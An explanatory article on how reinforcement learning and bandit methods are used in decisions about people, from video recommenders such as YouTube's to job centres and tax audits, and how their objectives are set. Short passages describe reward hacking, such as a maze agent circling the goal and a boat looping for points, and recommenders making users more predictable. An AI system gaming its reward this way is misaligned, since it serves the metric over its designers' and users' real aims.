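# Reinforcement learning in decisions about people: where it is used and how its objectives are set

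## What a reinforcement learning system optimises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the highest total of a numerical reward. It is best known for playing board games and video games, and engineers also use it to control robots and cooling equipment. Companies and public bodies have since applied it, or considered applying it, to decisions about people, such as which posts someone reads, what premium a driver pays, and which tax return an inspector opens. The rules of chess define winning, but for a news feed or a tax office, someone has to decide what counts as success and express it as a number.

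### The parts of the problem

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) explains the vocabulary of reinforcement learning through a hypothetical video app. A clip starts playing as soon as the user opens the app. The user can swipe it away or watch it to the end, and either way another clip follows. The learning system, called the agent, chooses that next clip.

Choosing a clip is the *action*. The *state* is the information used to make that choice. Here it is a record of the clips the user has watched or skipped, with the time, the topic and the share of each clip that played. Strictly speaking, a state must contain everything about the past that helps to predict what comes next. The app's record leaves out much of this, such as the user's mood or the exam she has tomorrow. Engineers treat such records as the state anyway. Gilbert and colleagues warn that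 a system with too little information to predict what follows can behave in ways its designers did not foresee.

A *transition* is the move from one state to the next after an action. It usually involves chance. For example, after a third cookery clip in a row, a user might stay with probability 0.8 and close the app with probability 0.2. The company does not know these probabilities. Much of the appeal of reinforcement learning is that the system can learn without being given them, using samples of what users do.

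The *policy* is the rule that maps a state to an action. A programmer could write one by hand, such as showing recent clips on the topic that the user most often watches to the end. That policy would bore some users, and it would never test whether a user likes a new topic. With reinforcement learning, the designers specify only the general form of the rule, as a function from viewing history to next clip, and the system learns the details. The designers must also supply a *reward*, a number that the system receives after each action. The natural choice here is the number of seconds watched. The system shows clips, records how long the user watches, and shifts its policy towards actions that led to more viewing time.

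Seconds watched is a proxy, a stand-in for something harder to measure. People presumably open a video app to enjoy themselves or learn something, and few want to spend as long as possible in it.

### Adding up rewards over time

A clip shown today can affect whether the user comes back tomorrow. Reinforcement learning therefore maximises a total over time, and the usual total gives later rewards less weight. Henderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Ads*, a survey of possible uses of these methods in government, give the standard formula. Written out term by term, the value of being in state s under a given policy is

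V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

where r₀ is the reward for the action taken now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. E stands for the average over everything that chance might bring. The Greek letter γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. A reward three steps away counts for γ³ of its face value, which is an eighth if γ is 0.5 and nearly three quarters if γ is 0.9.

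Suppose the app can show one of two clips. Clip A earns a reward of 10 today, after which the user leaves for good. Clip B earns 4 today and 4 on each of the next four days, because the user keeps coming back. With a discount factor of 0.5, clip B is worth 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 7.75, so the system shows clip A. With a discount factor of 0.9, clip B is worth 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + 2.92 + 2.62, or about 16.4, so the system shows clip B. The system switches to clip B once the discount factor exceeds roughly 0.64.

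These two systems have the same users and the same reward. The horizon, meaning how far ahead rewards still count, is therefore a choice of objective, and whoever sets the discount factor makes that choice. A fixed cut-off has the same effect. Without discounting, clip B loses if rewards are summed over two days (8 against 10) and wins if they are summed over three (12 against 10).

The value of a state equals the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state, so the learning algorithm can work backwards and never needs to add up a long series at once. On the last of clip B's five days the value is 4. On the fourth day it is 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.6, on the third 4 + 0.9 × 7.6 = 10.84, and two more steps bring it to 16.4 on the first day. Many algorithms keep a running estimate of such values and, after each action, adjust it towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate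 for the next state. Over many repetitions, the later rewards come to be reflected in the estimate for the clip that started the chain.

Real systems discount future rewards very differently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a system on the Chinese shopping site Taobao that scores newly listed items in daily steps with a discount factor of 0.5, so a sale tomorrow counts half as much as a sale today. Meta's system for bidding in advertising auctions uses a factor of 0.9998 per minute, so a reward one day later keeps about three quarters of its weight. A discount factor is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the length of the step. In a trial of automatic cooling control in two commercial buildings, the engineers dropped discounting and used total energy use over a fixed period, because they found that facility managers could reason about a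 fixed period more easily.

Gilbert and colleagues hold that neither a long nor a short horizon is good in itself, so a longer horizon is not necessarily the more responsible choice. The clip example supports this view. Clip B may bring the user back because it was worth watching or because it ended on a cliffhanger, and the sum of rewards is the same in both cases.

### Bandits and predictors

Many of the systems companies run are simpler than this. A *bandit* treats each choice as if it earned its reward immediately and had no effect on later situations. Given the two clips, it compares their immediate rewards, 10 and 4, and shows clip A, as a system with a discount factor of zero would. A *contextual bandit* first receives some features of the case, such as the user's age or the hour of the day. It can learn that clip A suits one group and clip B another, but it still ignores how its choices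 affect later situations.

Designers can make the bandit account for later viewing by including it in the reward. If they define the reward as all viewing over the next five days, clip B scores 20 and the bandit picks it. But each result then takes five days to arrive, and there is no good way to tell which of the clips shown in the meantime led to the viewing.

Gilbert and colleagues see some advantage in the bandit's focus on immediate reward when a system deals with people. An algorithm that does not model how its choices change people cannot plan to change them. But people still change, and because the algorithm does not account for those changes, the company's staff have to watch for them.

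*Supervised prediction* is further from reinforcement learning. A supervised model learns from past examples with known answers to predict the answers for new ones, such as how many seconds a user will watch a clip. Its designers judge it by accuracy, so correctly predicting that a user will hate a clip counts as much as correctly predicting that she will love it. To turn predictions into decisions, somebody has to add a rule. The simplest is to show the clip with the highest predicted watch time, which makes watch time the quantity the app maximises.

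The same public task can take any of these forms. Henderson and colleagues imagine a city that can afford to inspect only some of its bridges and buildings each year. A bandit would send inspectors where repair looks most urgent now. Reinforcement learning proper would draw up a maintenance schedule that keeps discounted future costs low, accounting for how structures decay and how each repair affects that decay. Active learning would aim to build an accurate model of which structures need inspection, at the lowest cost. It would choose the inspections that improve the model most, so it might send an inspector to a bridge that is probably sound.

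Which form fits is partly an empirical question. According to Rawat, Facebook's platform for building such systems runs two checks on the data before any training. If nothing in the current state helps to predict the next state, there is no sequence to plan over, and ordinary prediction is enough. If no feature of the state both responds to the action and predicts the reward, it is a bandit problem.

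### Exploration

A system that learns from its own choices learns only about the options it tries. Say the app correctly expects 30 seconds of viewing from a comedy clip but expects only 25 from a cookery clip, which the user would actually watch for 40. If the app always shows the clip with the higher estimate, it will keep showing comedy and never collect the data that would correct its estimate for cookery. Each comedy clip then yields 10 seconds less viewing than the best available choice. Researchers call the running total of such losses *regret*.

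The remedy is *exploration*, which means taking an action that does not look best in order to learn what it does. The simplest method picks a clip at random, say, one time in twenty. After enough cookery clips, the estimate for cookery climbs past 30 and the app starts showing mostly cookery, though it still picks an occasional comedy clip even though comedy now has the lower estimate. Other methods favour options whose value is more uncertain. One adds a bonus to the estimates of options with little data. Another, Thompson sampling, shows each clip with a probability equal to its chance of being the best, given the evidence so far, so it explores less as evidence accumulates.

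Exploration has a cost, and some particular user bears it. In a video app the cost is a dull half-minute.

### Learning in use and learning from records

In *online* learning, the system updates its policy as it operates, using the results of its own actions. In *offline* learning, it trains on a fixed record of past decisions, usually made by another system or human staff, and doesn't try out its own actions until training is over. Offline learning suits settings where mistakes are expensive. Meta trains its bidding system this way because, as Rawat reports, even a slightly poor bidding policy can lose millions of dollars within hours.

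The record, however, contains no evidence about clips that the old system never showed, so the algorithm may overestimate their value with no data to correct it. Off-policy evaluation, which uses the same record to estimate how well the new policy would do, also lacks evidence about those clips. Gilbert and colleagues add that a policy learned offline has fewer chances to find unintended ways of earning reward, but becomes outdated as conditions diverge from those in the data.

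Many working systems learn from both existing logs and live use. Facebook's system for deciding whether to send a user a notification learned its first policy entirely from the previous system's logs. Engineers then let it handle a fraction of live traffic with some exploration, and retrained it every day on the data it produced. According to Rawat, it initially matched the old system in live comparisons, then outperformed it as the new data replaced the old logs.

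### Retrained predictors and "human-driven" reinforcement learning

Daily retraining also makes the distinction between prediction and reinforcement learning less clear. If the app uses a supervised model with the rule "show the clip with the highest predicted time", and engineers retrain the model each night on the day's viewing, the model learns from responses to clips that its previous version selected. The app shows clips, records the responses and is updated before it shows more, which is the cycle of reinforcement learning at a slower pace. This is also a feedback loop, in which decisions affect the data used to make later decisions.

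The resemblance to reinforcement learning is only partial. The nightly training reduces prediction error and does not add up future rewards, so it has no discount factor, and the app explores only if someone programs it to. But the loop has effects that testing accuracy on old data would not reveal. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of a celebrity's face in a video's thumbnail, which at first predicts clicks well. Once a recommender rewards it, makers of poor videos put celebrities on their thumbnails too, and the link between face and clicks weakens. Retraining on fresh data can adjust the model to such shifts, but a model that changes the people it predicts can also score well by making them more predictable, for example by leading a user to watch only one kind of clip.

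People can also provide the feedback loop. A company's engineers deploy a model, watch the business figures, alter the model or the rule around it, and keep the versions that do better. Gilbert and colleagues call companies' strategic deployment of machine learning "human-driven RL", because they think the decision-maker may be a machine, an engineer or some combination. The phrase is a loose metaphor, since such a company has no written reward function, and its staff may pursue several figures at once and change their minds. But it is useful, because the figure they use to choose between versions acts much like a reward, whether or not it appears in the code. Public bodies do something similar without any algorithm. The US Environmental Protection Agency has to decide each year where to send its investigators, and Henderson and colleagues argue that many such routines are already sequential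 decision systems that nobody has formalised.

The name "reinforcement learning" is a poor guide to what a system does. Many systems described that way are bandits or regularly retrained predictors. Rawat classifies even the reinforcement learning step behind InstructGPT, the language model that OpenAI tuned on human comparisons of its answers, as a one-step bandit. The model writes one response to a prompt, a second model scores it, and the episode ends. The label "real-world" is also unreliable, because many papers that use it report only simulations or tests on historical data. Each case in the following sections is therefore labelled by method (reinforcement learning proper, a bandit or a retrained predictor) and by status (live, tested in a trial or confined to simulation).

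## How decisions about people differ from games and robotics

Games suit reinforcement learning unusually well. *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby, 2021) lists four conditions under which the methods of the time worked best: a well-defined environment, a clear reward that the system cannot easily exploit, quick and plentiful interaction, and a lot of computing power. The paper adds that real problems rarely meet all four.

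A robot arm that learns to pick objects out of a bin meets some of these conditions, but a decision about a person usually meets fewer. One example is a job centre deciding which unemployed people to offer a training course.

| | Board or video game | Robot arm | Decision about a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward | Mostly the rules | Engineers, who can usually agree on what success looks like | An organisation whose members may disagree |
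| Faithful simulator | The game itself | Partial | Rarely |
| Reset after a failure | Exact | Approximate | None |
| Cost of exploration | Computing time | Time, wear and breakages, at the owner's expense | Worse treatment for some particular person |
| Delay before the outcome | Seconds to hours | Usually seconds | Often weeks to years |
| Reaction of the environment | Opponents adapt within fixed rules | Objects shift and parts wear | People change their behaviour |
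| Outcome of the action not taken | Replay the position | Try again with a similar object | Never visible for the same person |

### Where the reward comes from

Even a game can have a misleading score. Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, mentions a boat that got stuck in a loop earning reward instead of completing its task. Taylor argues that reinforcement learning depends on people at every stage, including how the problem is set up. Researchers usually start with fixed actions, states and rewards, but a business has to define all three. Allowing too few actions may rule out the best policy, while allowing too many slows learning.

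Engineers also have to design a reward for a robot arm. They may want speed, low energy use and little wear as well as a firm grip (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*). But anyone can see whether the arm is holding the object, and the trade-offs mostly concern one owner's costs.

At the job centre, success might mean any job within six months, higher earnings after two years, or work that the person wants to keep. The director, the taxpayer and the jobseeker could reasonably define success differently. And if the centre counts only the jobs found by people who took the course, it will get the best results on this measure by offering places to those who would have found work anyway.

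*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) also reports this uncertainty in commercial and industrial systems. Owners often do not know clearly what they want to optimise, and training on one measure reveals others that they also need to protect. The paper also warns against judging a policy by its average reward, because a recommender has to work for every user. The average can rise while a minority of people do worse.

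### Simulators, resets and failed attempts

A learning system has beaten champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, attribute its success partly to the simulator. Engineers trained the system entirely inside the game, where crashes cause no real damage, and then raced it without further learning. Opponents varied from race to race, but the controls, the reward and the physics stayed the same.

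Roboticists have simulators too, but policies trained only in simulation often fail on physical robots. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, a paper on systems that keep learning in use, list the reasons: friction and mass are hard to model, camera images differ from rendered ones, sensors lag, and parts wear out. Engineers can vary the simulator's settings during training so that the policy doesn't depend on one exact value of friction, but they still need to train it on the real machine. According to *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025), most algorithms need millions of interactions, which take time, wear out hardware and can be unsafe. After a failure such as a dropped cup, though, engineers can replace the object and repeat the trial.

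It is hard to build an accurate simulator of how people respond to decisions. The Interconnects blog post *Constructing Axes for Reinforcement Learning Policy* contrasts power grids with medicine. Engineers know the equations that govern electricity and can exclude actions that would cut the power, while knowledge of the human body is much less complete. Similarly, nobody has equations for how a jobseeker responds to a course. A job centre could build a simulator from its records, but the simulator would have the same gaps as the records.

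The centre also cannot reset a failed attempt. Someone who has spent four months on the wrong course is four months older, has less benefit entitlement left and may have less patience for the next offer. Behdin and colleagues use a mathematical model, proposed by other researchers, that accounts for this. The usual model allows a system to return to a state it has visited before. In the newer one, the next observation depends on the whole history of actions and observations, which only gets longer, so no situation ever recurs exactly. Robots never return to exactly the same situation either, but for a robot arm an approximate return is usually good enough.

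Exploration is therefore riskier when decisions affect people. Gazi and colleagues say it is limited because it may harm people, burden them, or drive them away. A user who gets too many badly timed prompts from a health app may delete it, and the system can then collect no more data about her.

Designers can work around a shortage of data, but some of their methods change what the system pursues. Pooling data across users makes early decisions steadier but pulls them towards whatever suits the average person. Lowering the discount factor also makes learning steadier, because distant rewards are noisy and hard to estimate, but it favours short-term outcomes. Designers who lack data can therefore shorten the system's horizon without having decided that later outcomes matter less.

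### Late outcomes and people who react

The result of a robot arm's movement is visible almost at once, but the effect of a drug or an advertising campaign may take months to appear, and the reward for a recommendation can take weeks. Designers often replace such a late outcome with an earlier one. A job centre, for example, might use attendance in the second week of a training course instead of employment after a year. This works only if whatever raises attendance also raises employment, and free lunches might raise only attendance.

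The environment may also change in response to the system. A Go player adapts to her opponent, but the rules of Go do not change. Gilbert and colleagues use the term *exo-feedback* for cases in which the policy changes the wider setting. If the centre sends thousands of people on one course, employers may come to value its certificate less. People can also react strategically. Henderson and colleagues describe how a group of similar organisations could pool their resources and fight every audit. After enough failed audits, an algorithm would learn to stop auditing the whole group.

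### Judging a new policy from old records

A programmer can test a new chess policy by playing a thousand games with it. A job centre would rather know how a new policy performs before applying it to anyone, so it has to rely on its existing records. Each record shows what happened after the action that staff took, but not what would have happened if they had taken a different action.

Off-policy evaluation tries to fill this gap. A common method is *inverse propensity weighting*, also called importance sampling. The propensity is the probability with which the old policy chose the recorded action. The estimated value of the new policy is

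V = (1/n) × Σ [ π(a|x) / μ(a|x) ] × r

where n is the number of records, x the recorded features of a case, a the action taken and r the reward. The old policy chose that action with probability μ, and the new one would choose it with probability π. Actions that the new policy favours more than the old one did get a weight above 1.

Suppose the centre used a lottery to assign 10% of 1,000 people to a course (B) and the rest to no course (A), and 30 of the 100 people assigned to B found work. An evaluation of a policy that always chooses B gives each B record a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and each A record a weight of zero. The 30 successes then count as 300 out of 1,000, an estimated success rate of 30%.

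If the lottery instead chooses B for only 1% of people, ten people take the course, three find work, and each success has a weight of 100. The estimate is again 30%, but it is based on only ten people. One more success would raise it to 40%, compared with 31% under the 10% lottery.

With a single lottery for everyone, the weighted estimate equals the plain success rate among course-takers. The weights matter when the old policy treated groups differently. Suppose 500 people had worked recently and 500 had not. Caseworkers offered the course to 80 of the recent workers, and 28 of them found jobs. They offered it to 20 of the others, and 2 of them found jobs. The plain rate is still 30 out of 100. But the propensities, or chances of being offered the course, are now 0.16 and 0.04, so the weighted total is 28/0.16 + 2/0.04 = 175 + 50 = 225 out of 1,000, or 22.5%. The plain rate was too high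 because caseworkers had favoured people with better prospects.

The correction works only if the records contain the reason for the choice. Suppose the two groups instead differed in motivation, which caseworkers judged at interview but never recorded. The analyst sees only that 10% of people took the course, and so estimates 30%, although the right answer is still 22.5%. A million more records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

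If the caseworkers had never chosen B, there would be no B records to weight. Similarly, if nobody over 60 ever took the course, the records contain no evidence about how people over 60 would do on it. An analyst can fit a model that predicts the missing outcomes, or combine a model with weighting in a *doubly robust* estimate, which gives the right answer in large samples if either the model or the propensities are correct. Both approaches extrapolate if nobody took the action. Cautious methods of offline learning therefore lower their estimates for actions with few records or keep the new policy close to the old one, which tends to preserve whatever the old policy did.

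Evaluating a new policy from past records is much harder for sequences of decisions, because the probabilities multiply. If the old policy chose B one time in ten at each of five monthly decisions, only one record in 100,000 would show B five times in a row. Insurers also have sparse data, with few sales at many prices, and sparse data contribute to the dispute over how to evaluate treatment policies for sepsis. The best remedy is to randomise some decisions from the start and record the probabilities, which means accepting that some of those decisions may turn out worse.

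### Four design choices and their risks

Designers determine much of a system's behaviour before any data arrive. Gilbert and colleagues identify four design choices: how far ahead the system plans, what it is rewarded for, which information it uses, and how many learning agents share the environment. They describe a risk of each, mostly with examples from self-driving cars.

A system's **horizon** is how far ahead it plans. A self-driving car that plans only a moment ahead may learn to slam on its brakes just before a stop sign. One that plans very far ahead may crawl along to save fuel or to prepare for congestion miles away. The paper links the choice of horizon to the risk of *inappropriate flow* of information. To plan over a wider horizon, a system needs data from more parts of life, and these data may pass between parties who would not normally share them. For example, a job centre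 planning ten years ahead would find health and tax records useful.

Rewards carry the risk of *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns the reward in a way its designers did not want. In the paper's example, an agent earns more reward the closer it gets to a goal, and it learns to go around a maze instead of through it. Designers can look for such problems by removing one component of the reward at a time and watching how the agent's behaviour changes. However, several definitions of the reward may pass this test, and the choice among them is then not purely technical.

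**Information.** Designers leave out data to make learning easier. A car that keeps a standard distance from everyone is much easier to train than one that follows pedestrians' eyes to guess who will cross. Gilbert and colleagues link this choice to *regulatory capture*, which normally means that an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. They fear that if one company's system dominated the roads, its sensors would determine which signals count, and public authorities might redesign the roads to suit them. This link is the weakest of the four pairings, because an agency can lose its independence whatever data a system uses. In decisions about individuals, a more immediate danger is that the system ignores something important about the person.

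**Number of agents.** When several systems learn side by side, each has to respond to the others. The associated risk is *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure tends to stop being useful once people try to control it. The paper's example is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms reacted to one another and the market briefly lost a trillion dollars. The law can also apply to a single learning system, as when people put celebrities on video thumbnails in response to a recommender.

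Gilbert and colleagues argue from examples and do not measure how often each choice leads to its risk. The four choices are more useful as a list of things to document, as in their proposed "reward reports", than for predicting which harm will follow.

### The advertisement fallacy

Online advertising meets most of the favourable conditions. An advertiser can show millions of adverts, often sees a click within seconds, and loses little on a bad choice. Henderson and colleagues use the term "advertisement fallacy" for applying methods that worked in advertising unchanged to government services. Researchers and agencies that buy off-the-shelf software are both prone to it.

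Agencies usually have several objectives. The US Environmental Protection Agency wants to catch serious polluters but also needs to estimate how common violations are overall. Inspecting only suspicious facilities would distort that estimate, so inspectors also have to visit some facilities that look clean. An advertiser would consider comparable effort wasted, but a public agency may be legally required to produce the estimate.

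Results also arrive late and in batches. Brazil's federal anti-corruption agency must choose a whole year's audits of local governments before seeing any of their results, and an audit can take years. The delay probably depends on the size of the government, so the first results may not be typical. A predictive model could still help. Henderson and colleagues cite research estimating that choosing audits with one would have caught nearly twice as much corruption as choosing at random, though the agency did not deploy the model.

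Public data are often scarce and unreliable. When a food safety law changes, inspectors may start recording different things, and a model trained on the old forms may no longer get the inputs it needs. Two health inspectors can also give the same restaurant very different scores. An algorithm that used those scores without adjusting for differences between inspectors would send more inspections to the districts with the strictest inspectors, and new records from those districts would seem to confirm the choice. Police patrols can produce a similar feedback loop.

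An advertiser can use any pattern that predicts clicks, but a government agency may have to justify the patterns it relies on. Henderson and colleagues describe a medical model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. These patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them quickly and thoroughly. A system that gave them less care based on that rating would have endangered them. US administrative law forbids "arbitrary and capricious" decisions, and on one reading this requires an agency to have causally sound reasons. How far the rule applies to algorithms is open to debate.

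Finally, agencies have to show that a system works, often with little data, which can favour simpler methods. One public health authority chose a basic bandit algorithm to allocate Covid tests, partly because a more complex model would have been harder to validate.

Some of these differences are matters of degree, since commercial recommender systems also have delayed rewards and changing user behaviour. But the duties to give reasons and to estimate overall rates would remain even with more data.

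### What has become easier since 2019

A 2019 paper by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues lists nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning in practice: learning from fixed logs, learning from few live samples, very large sets of states and actions, safety constraints, environments that are partly hidden or changing, unclear or multiple rewards, the need for explanations, the need for fast responses, and delays. In a 2020 follow-up, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues tested two leading algorithms on simulated bodies that had to balance or walk. Both algorithms failed quickly when the researchers combined several of the obstacles, even in mild form.

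Learning on live systems has since become more practical for some companies. Behdin and colleagues describe how the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced reinforcement learning in 2021 to match drivers with riders. The system updates its estimates live as matches succeed or fail. It has to plan ahead because each match moves a driver to another part of the city. Lyft tested it by switching the service back and forth between the old and new methods, and credited it with over $30 million in extra revenue a year.

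Cursor, a company that makes programming software, updates its live code-completion system about every two hours, using users' responses to its suggestions. The service handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor reported that the system made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. The reward for each suggestion arrives immediately, so the task has the form of a bandit problem.

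Behdin and colleagues conclude that deployed systems that still receive a reward signal should never stop learning. Their examples support this where feedback is fast, plentiful and cheap, but a yearly round of inspections doesn't provide feedback of that kind. Whittlestone and colleagues point out that people may struggle to oversee a system that keeps changing, a drawback that the revenue figures don't measure.

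In robotics, one method learned to grasp real objects from 5,000 attempts, while an earlier one had needed 580,000. Yet the 2025 robotics review still lists the need for data among the main obstacles. *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more realistic set of test problems because existing ones still tended to assume full information and an unchanging world. Standard algorithms were competitive with rule-based methods on the new problems, but the problems are still simulations.

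Progress looks slower for systems that make decisions about people. Gazi and colleagues (January 2026) still see two central problems. The systems have too little interaction to learn from, and some changes are so large that designers have to rebuild the system. HeartSteps, an app that prompts people to walk, has been deployed four times, with groups ranging from inactive adults in the Midwest to adults with obesity in the Southwest. Language models may help by reading what people write. For example, if a user writes that her leg is sore, the system could cancel a walking prompt that her phone's sensor data would have allowed. But the survey found no study in which a language model used reasoning to choose from a fixed set of actions in live use with people.

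Better algorithms have helped most with problems of data and speed, but they do little to help an owner who doesn't know what to reward.

### Formalising decisions that agencies already make

Henderson and colleagues argue that an agency that responds to these difficulties by carrying on as before still makes the same trade-offs informally. For example, an environmental agency that combines investigators' hunches with some random checks is giving up some immediate results for information, without having written down the terms of that trade-off.

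A formal version forces the agency to do so. It might, for example, minimise

violations missed + α × error in the estimated violation rate

where α is a number that the agency chooses. With α at zero, inspectors visit only the facilities they suspect most. As α rises, they spread their visits more widely. Once the number is on paper, legislators and inspectors general can ask why it isn't higher or lower. The random visits bring a further benefit, since they help to show what inspections actually achieve. The agency can then correct a harmful rule after launch instead of having to foresee every effect beforehand.

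The effects of formalising an objective depend on how the agency does it. The public can't examine a formula that is kept secret. A written objective can also leave out considerations that staff used to apply without recording them, such as a jobseeker's sick parent, and a small mistake in it affects every case at once. Henderson and colleagues accept that formalising can do harm, and they ask for a cost-benefit analysis, gradual introduction, stress tests and continuing oversight. An agency can also write down its objective and use it only to check past decisions, leaving new ones to its staff.

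## How video platforms learn rankings by reinforcement

A video platform has to choose a handful of videos for each user from a catalogue of millions. Running a detailed model on every video at every visit would take too long, so large platforms narrow the choice in stages. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe four:

1. Fast models retrieve a short list of candidates from the catalogue.
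2. A larger model predicts how the user would respond to each candidate, such as the chance of a click and the watch time after it.
3. A formula combines the predictions into one score per video, and the system sorts the candidates by score.
4. Further rules adjust the order, for example to add variety.

The second stage is ordinary supervised prediction. The third stage contains much of the objective, because its formula determines how much each response counts. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum. Suppose the model predicts four minutes of viewing and a 1% chance of a like for video X, and three minutes and a 5% chance for video Y. With a weight of 1 per minute and 10 per like, X scores 4.1 and Y scores 3.5. With 50 per like, X scores 4.5 and Y scores 5.5, so Y ranks first. Engineers usually search for good weights by testing different settings, often with Bayesian optimisation,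 which uses the results so far to pick the next setting.

Platforms have tried using reinforcement learning both to replace the retrieval model in the first stage and to learn the score or its weights in the third.

### YouTube's REINFORCE recommender

YouTube has used reinforcement learning proper in the first stage of its live recommendation service. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes the system, which was one of several that proposed candidate videos. A separate model then ranked all the candidates together, so the learned policy never controlled the final page.

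The state is a summary of the user's viewing history. A neural network updates it after each video, using the page, the device and the time. The action is to recommend one video out of millions. The reward comes from responses such as clicks and watch time, and the system adds up the discounted rewards that follow each recommendation. Rawat gives the horizon as four to ten hours.

REINFORCE is an older algorithm that makes each past choice more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. It assumes that the policy being trained made those choices. YouTube's logs came mostly from other recommenders, so an uncorrected learner would favour whatever those recommenders had shown most. Chen and colleagues therefore weight each logged choice by π/μ, the ratio used in off-policy evaluation. Many of the other recommenders had not recorded the probabilities of their choices, so part of the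 network estimates μ from the logs. The correction covers only the current choice, not later ones in the sequence, which introduces some bias but keeps the weights from varying wildly. The engineers also cap each weight at about 20.

A second correction accounts for the fact that the system nominates several videos at once. If the policy draws K videos independently, a video with probability π appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − π)^K. With K = 16, a video needs a probability of only 4.2% to have an even chance of appearing, and there is little point in raising a video from 50% to 90%. Chen and colleagues multiply each update by the rate at which the chance of appearing rises with π. The full weight on a logged choice is then

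(π/μ) × K(1 − π)^(K−1) × R

where R is the discounted reward that followed. With K = 16, the middle factor is 15.8 for a video with a probability of 0.1%, 3.3 at 10% and 0.0005 at 50%. The policy therefore stops adding probability to near-certain nominations and promotes other promising videos. The derivation assumes that at most one video in the set earns a reward and that its value does not depend on the others.

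Two small simulations show what each correction does. In the first, ten items had rewards from 1 to 10, and the old policy showed the worst items most often. The learner favoured the middle items without the π/μ correction but found the best one with it. In the second, one item had a reward of 10, another 9 and the rest 1. The π/μ correction alone put almost all the probability on the best item, while the top-K version, set to choose two items, split it roughly 60 to 40 between the best two.

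YouTube ran A/B tests of the changes, giving one group of users the new version and another the old. The π/μ correction nearly tripled nominations of videos outside the historically top ranks. It raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53% but did not significantly change watch time. The top-K correction then raised watch time by 0.85% and cut the number of videos viewed by 0.16%, so the average view became about 1% longer. Setting K to 1 instead of 16 reduced watch time by 0.66%, and loosening the cap on the weights reduced it by 0.52%. Adding training data from a slice of traffic with random exploration raised watch time by 0.07%.

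None of these tests varied the discount factor. As Rawat points out, the paper therefore does not show that planning ahead contributed to the gains, which may come from fairer exposure of videos and better sets of nominations.

### SlateQ

A year later, a live trial on YouTube's homepage tested planning ahead more directly. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) treats the whole set of videos on display, called a slate, as the action. The state combines fairly fixed facts about the user with a summary of past recommendations and responses, and the reward is the user's engagement with the video they pick.

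The difficulty is the number of possible slates. There are more than 10²³ ways to choose ten videos from a thousand, far too many to learn a value for each. The SlateQ method avoids this by assuming that the user picks at most one video and that only the picked video affects the reward and what happens next. The value of a slate is then

Q(s, slate) = Σ P(user picks i from the slate) × Q(s, i)

where Q(s, i) is the long-term value of the user picking video i. The system needs to learn only one value per video, plus a model of how users choose.

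Suppose a user picks one video from a slate or picks nothing, with probabilities proportional to each option's appeal score. Picking nothing has an appeal of 1 and a value of 0, and video B has an appeal of 1 and a value of 20. Pairing B with video A, which has an appeal of 3 and a value of 5, gives the slate an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 7. Pairing B with video C, which has an appeal of 1 and a value of 4, gives (4 + 20)/3 = 8. C makes the better slate, although it is less appealing and less valuable than A, because A draws more clicks away from B.

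The live trial used SARSA, a learning rule that keeps a running estimate of each video's value and updates it using the slate the system actually showed next. These estimates reflect the long-run value of the existing recommender's choices, and the new policy uses them to select slates. Ie and colleagues report significantly more engagement than with recommendations based on immediate responses alone.

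### The Learned Ranking Function

YouTube's Learned Ranking Function works in the third stage and is reinforcement learning in the strict sense. It replaced a hand-designed scoring formula that engineers had tuned with Bayesian optimisation. YouTube launched it first on the Watch page, then on Home and Shorts.

The state consists of the user and the candidate videos, including the predictions from the second stage. The action is an ordering of the candidates. The main reward is what Wu and colleagues call "user satisfaction on watches", and other rewards, which they don't name, act as constraints.

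SlateQ ignored the position of a video in the list. The newer system assumes that a user reads from the top and, at each video, clicks, leaves the list or moves on. Leaving does not mean that the user is lost, since she may return through search or the homepage. The system therefore credits a video only with its *lift*, the future reward after a click minus the future reward if she leaves without clicking. Under these assumptions, the best order sorts videos by

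[ P(click) / (P(click) + P(leave)) ] × lift

For example, two videos might each have a lift of 4. Users click the first with probability 0.3 and leave with probability 0.1, so it scores 3. They click the second with probability 0.2 but leave with probability 0.02, so it scores 3.6 and is ranked first, because more users will stay to see the next video.

The model first learns the future reward after a user leaves a page, using pages on which nobody clicked. It then learns how much clicked videos add by fitting the reward that this first estimate does not explain. Finally, it learns the chances of clicking and leaving. It trains on the total rewards that actually followed in trajectories from the past few days. New versions train on a small share of traffic, such as 1%, and the system occasionally moves a random candidate to the top as exploration.

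YouTube ran each A/B test for about a week. A first version, which multiplied an ordinary click prediction by the lift, beat the old formula by 0.21% on the long-term satisfaction metric, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04% to 0.38%. Adding the model of clicking and leaving raised the metric a further 0.66% over that version. When the engineers set the value of leaving to zero, the overall metric fell by 0.46%, although the part that came from Watch-page suggestions rose by 0.2%. Without subtracting the value of leaving, the system credited the Watch page with viewing that would have happened elsewhere on YouTube.

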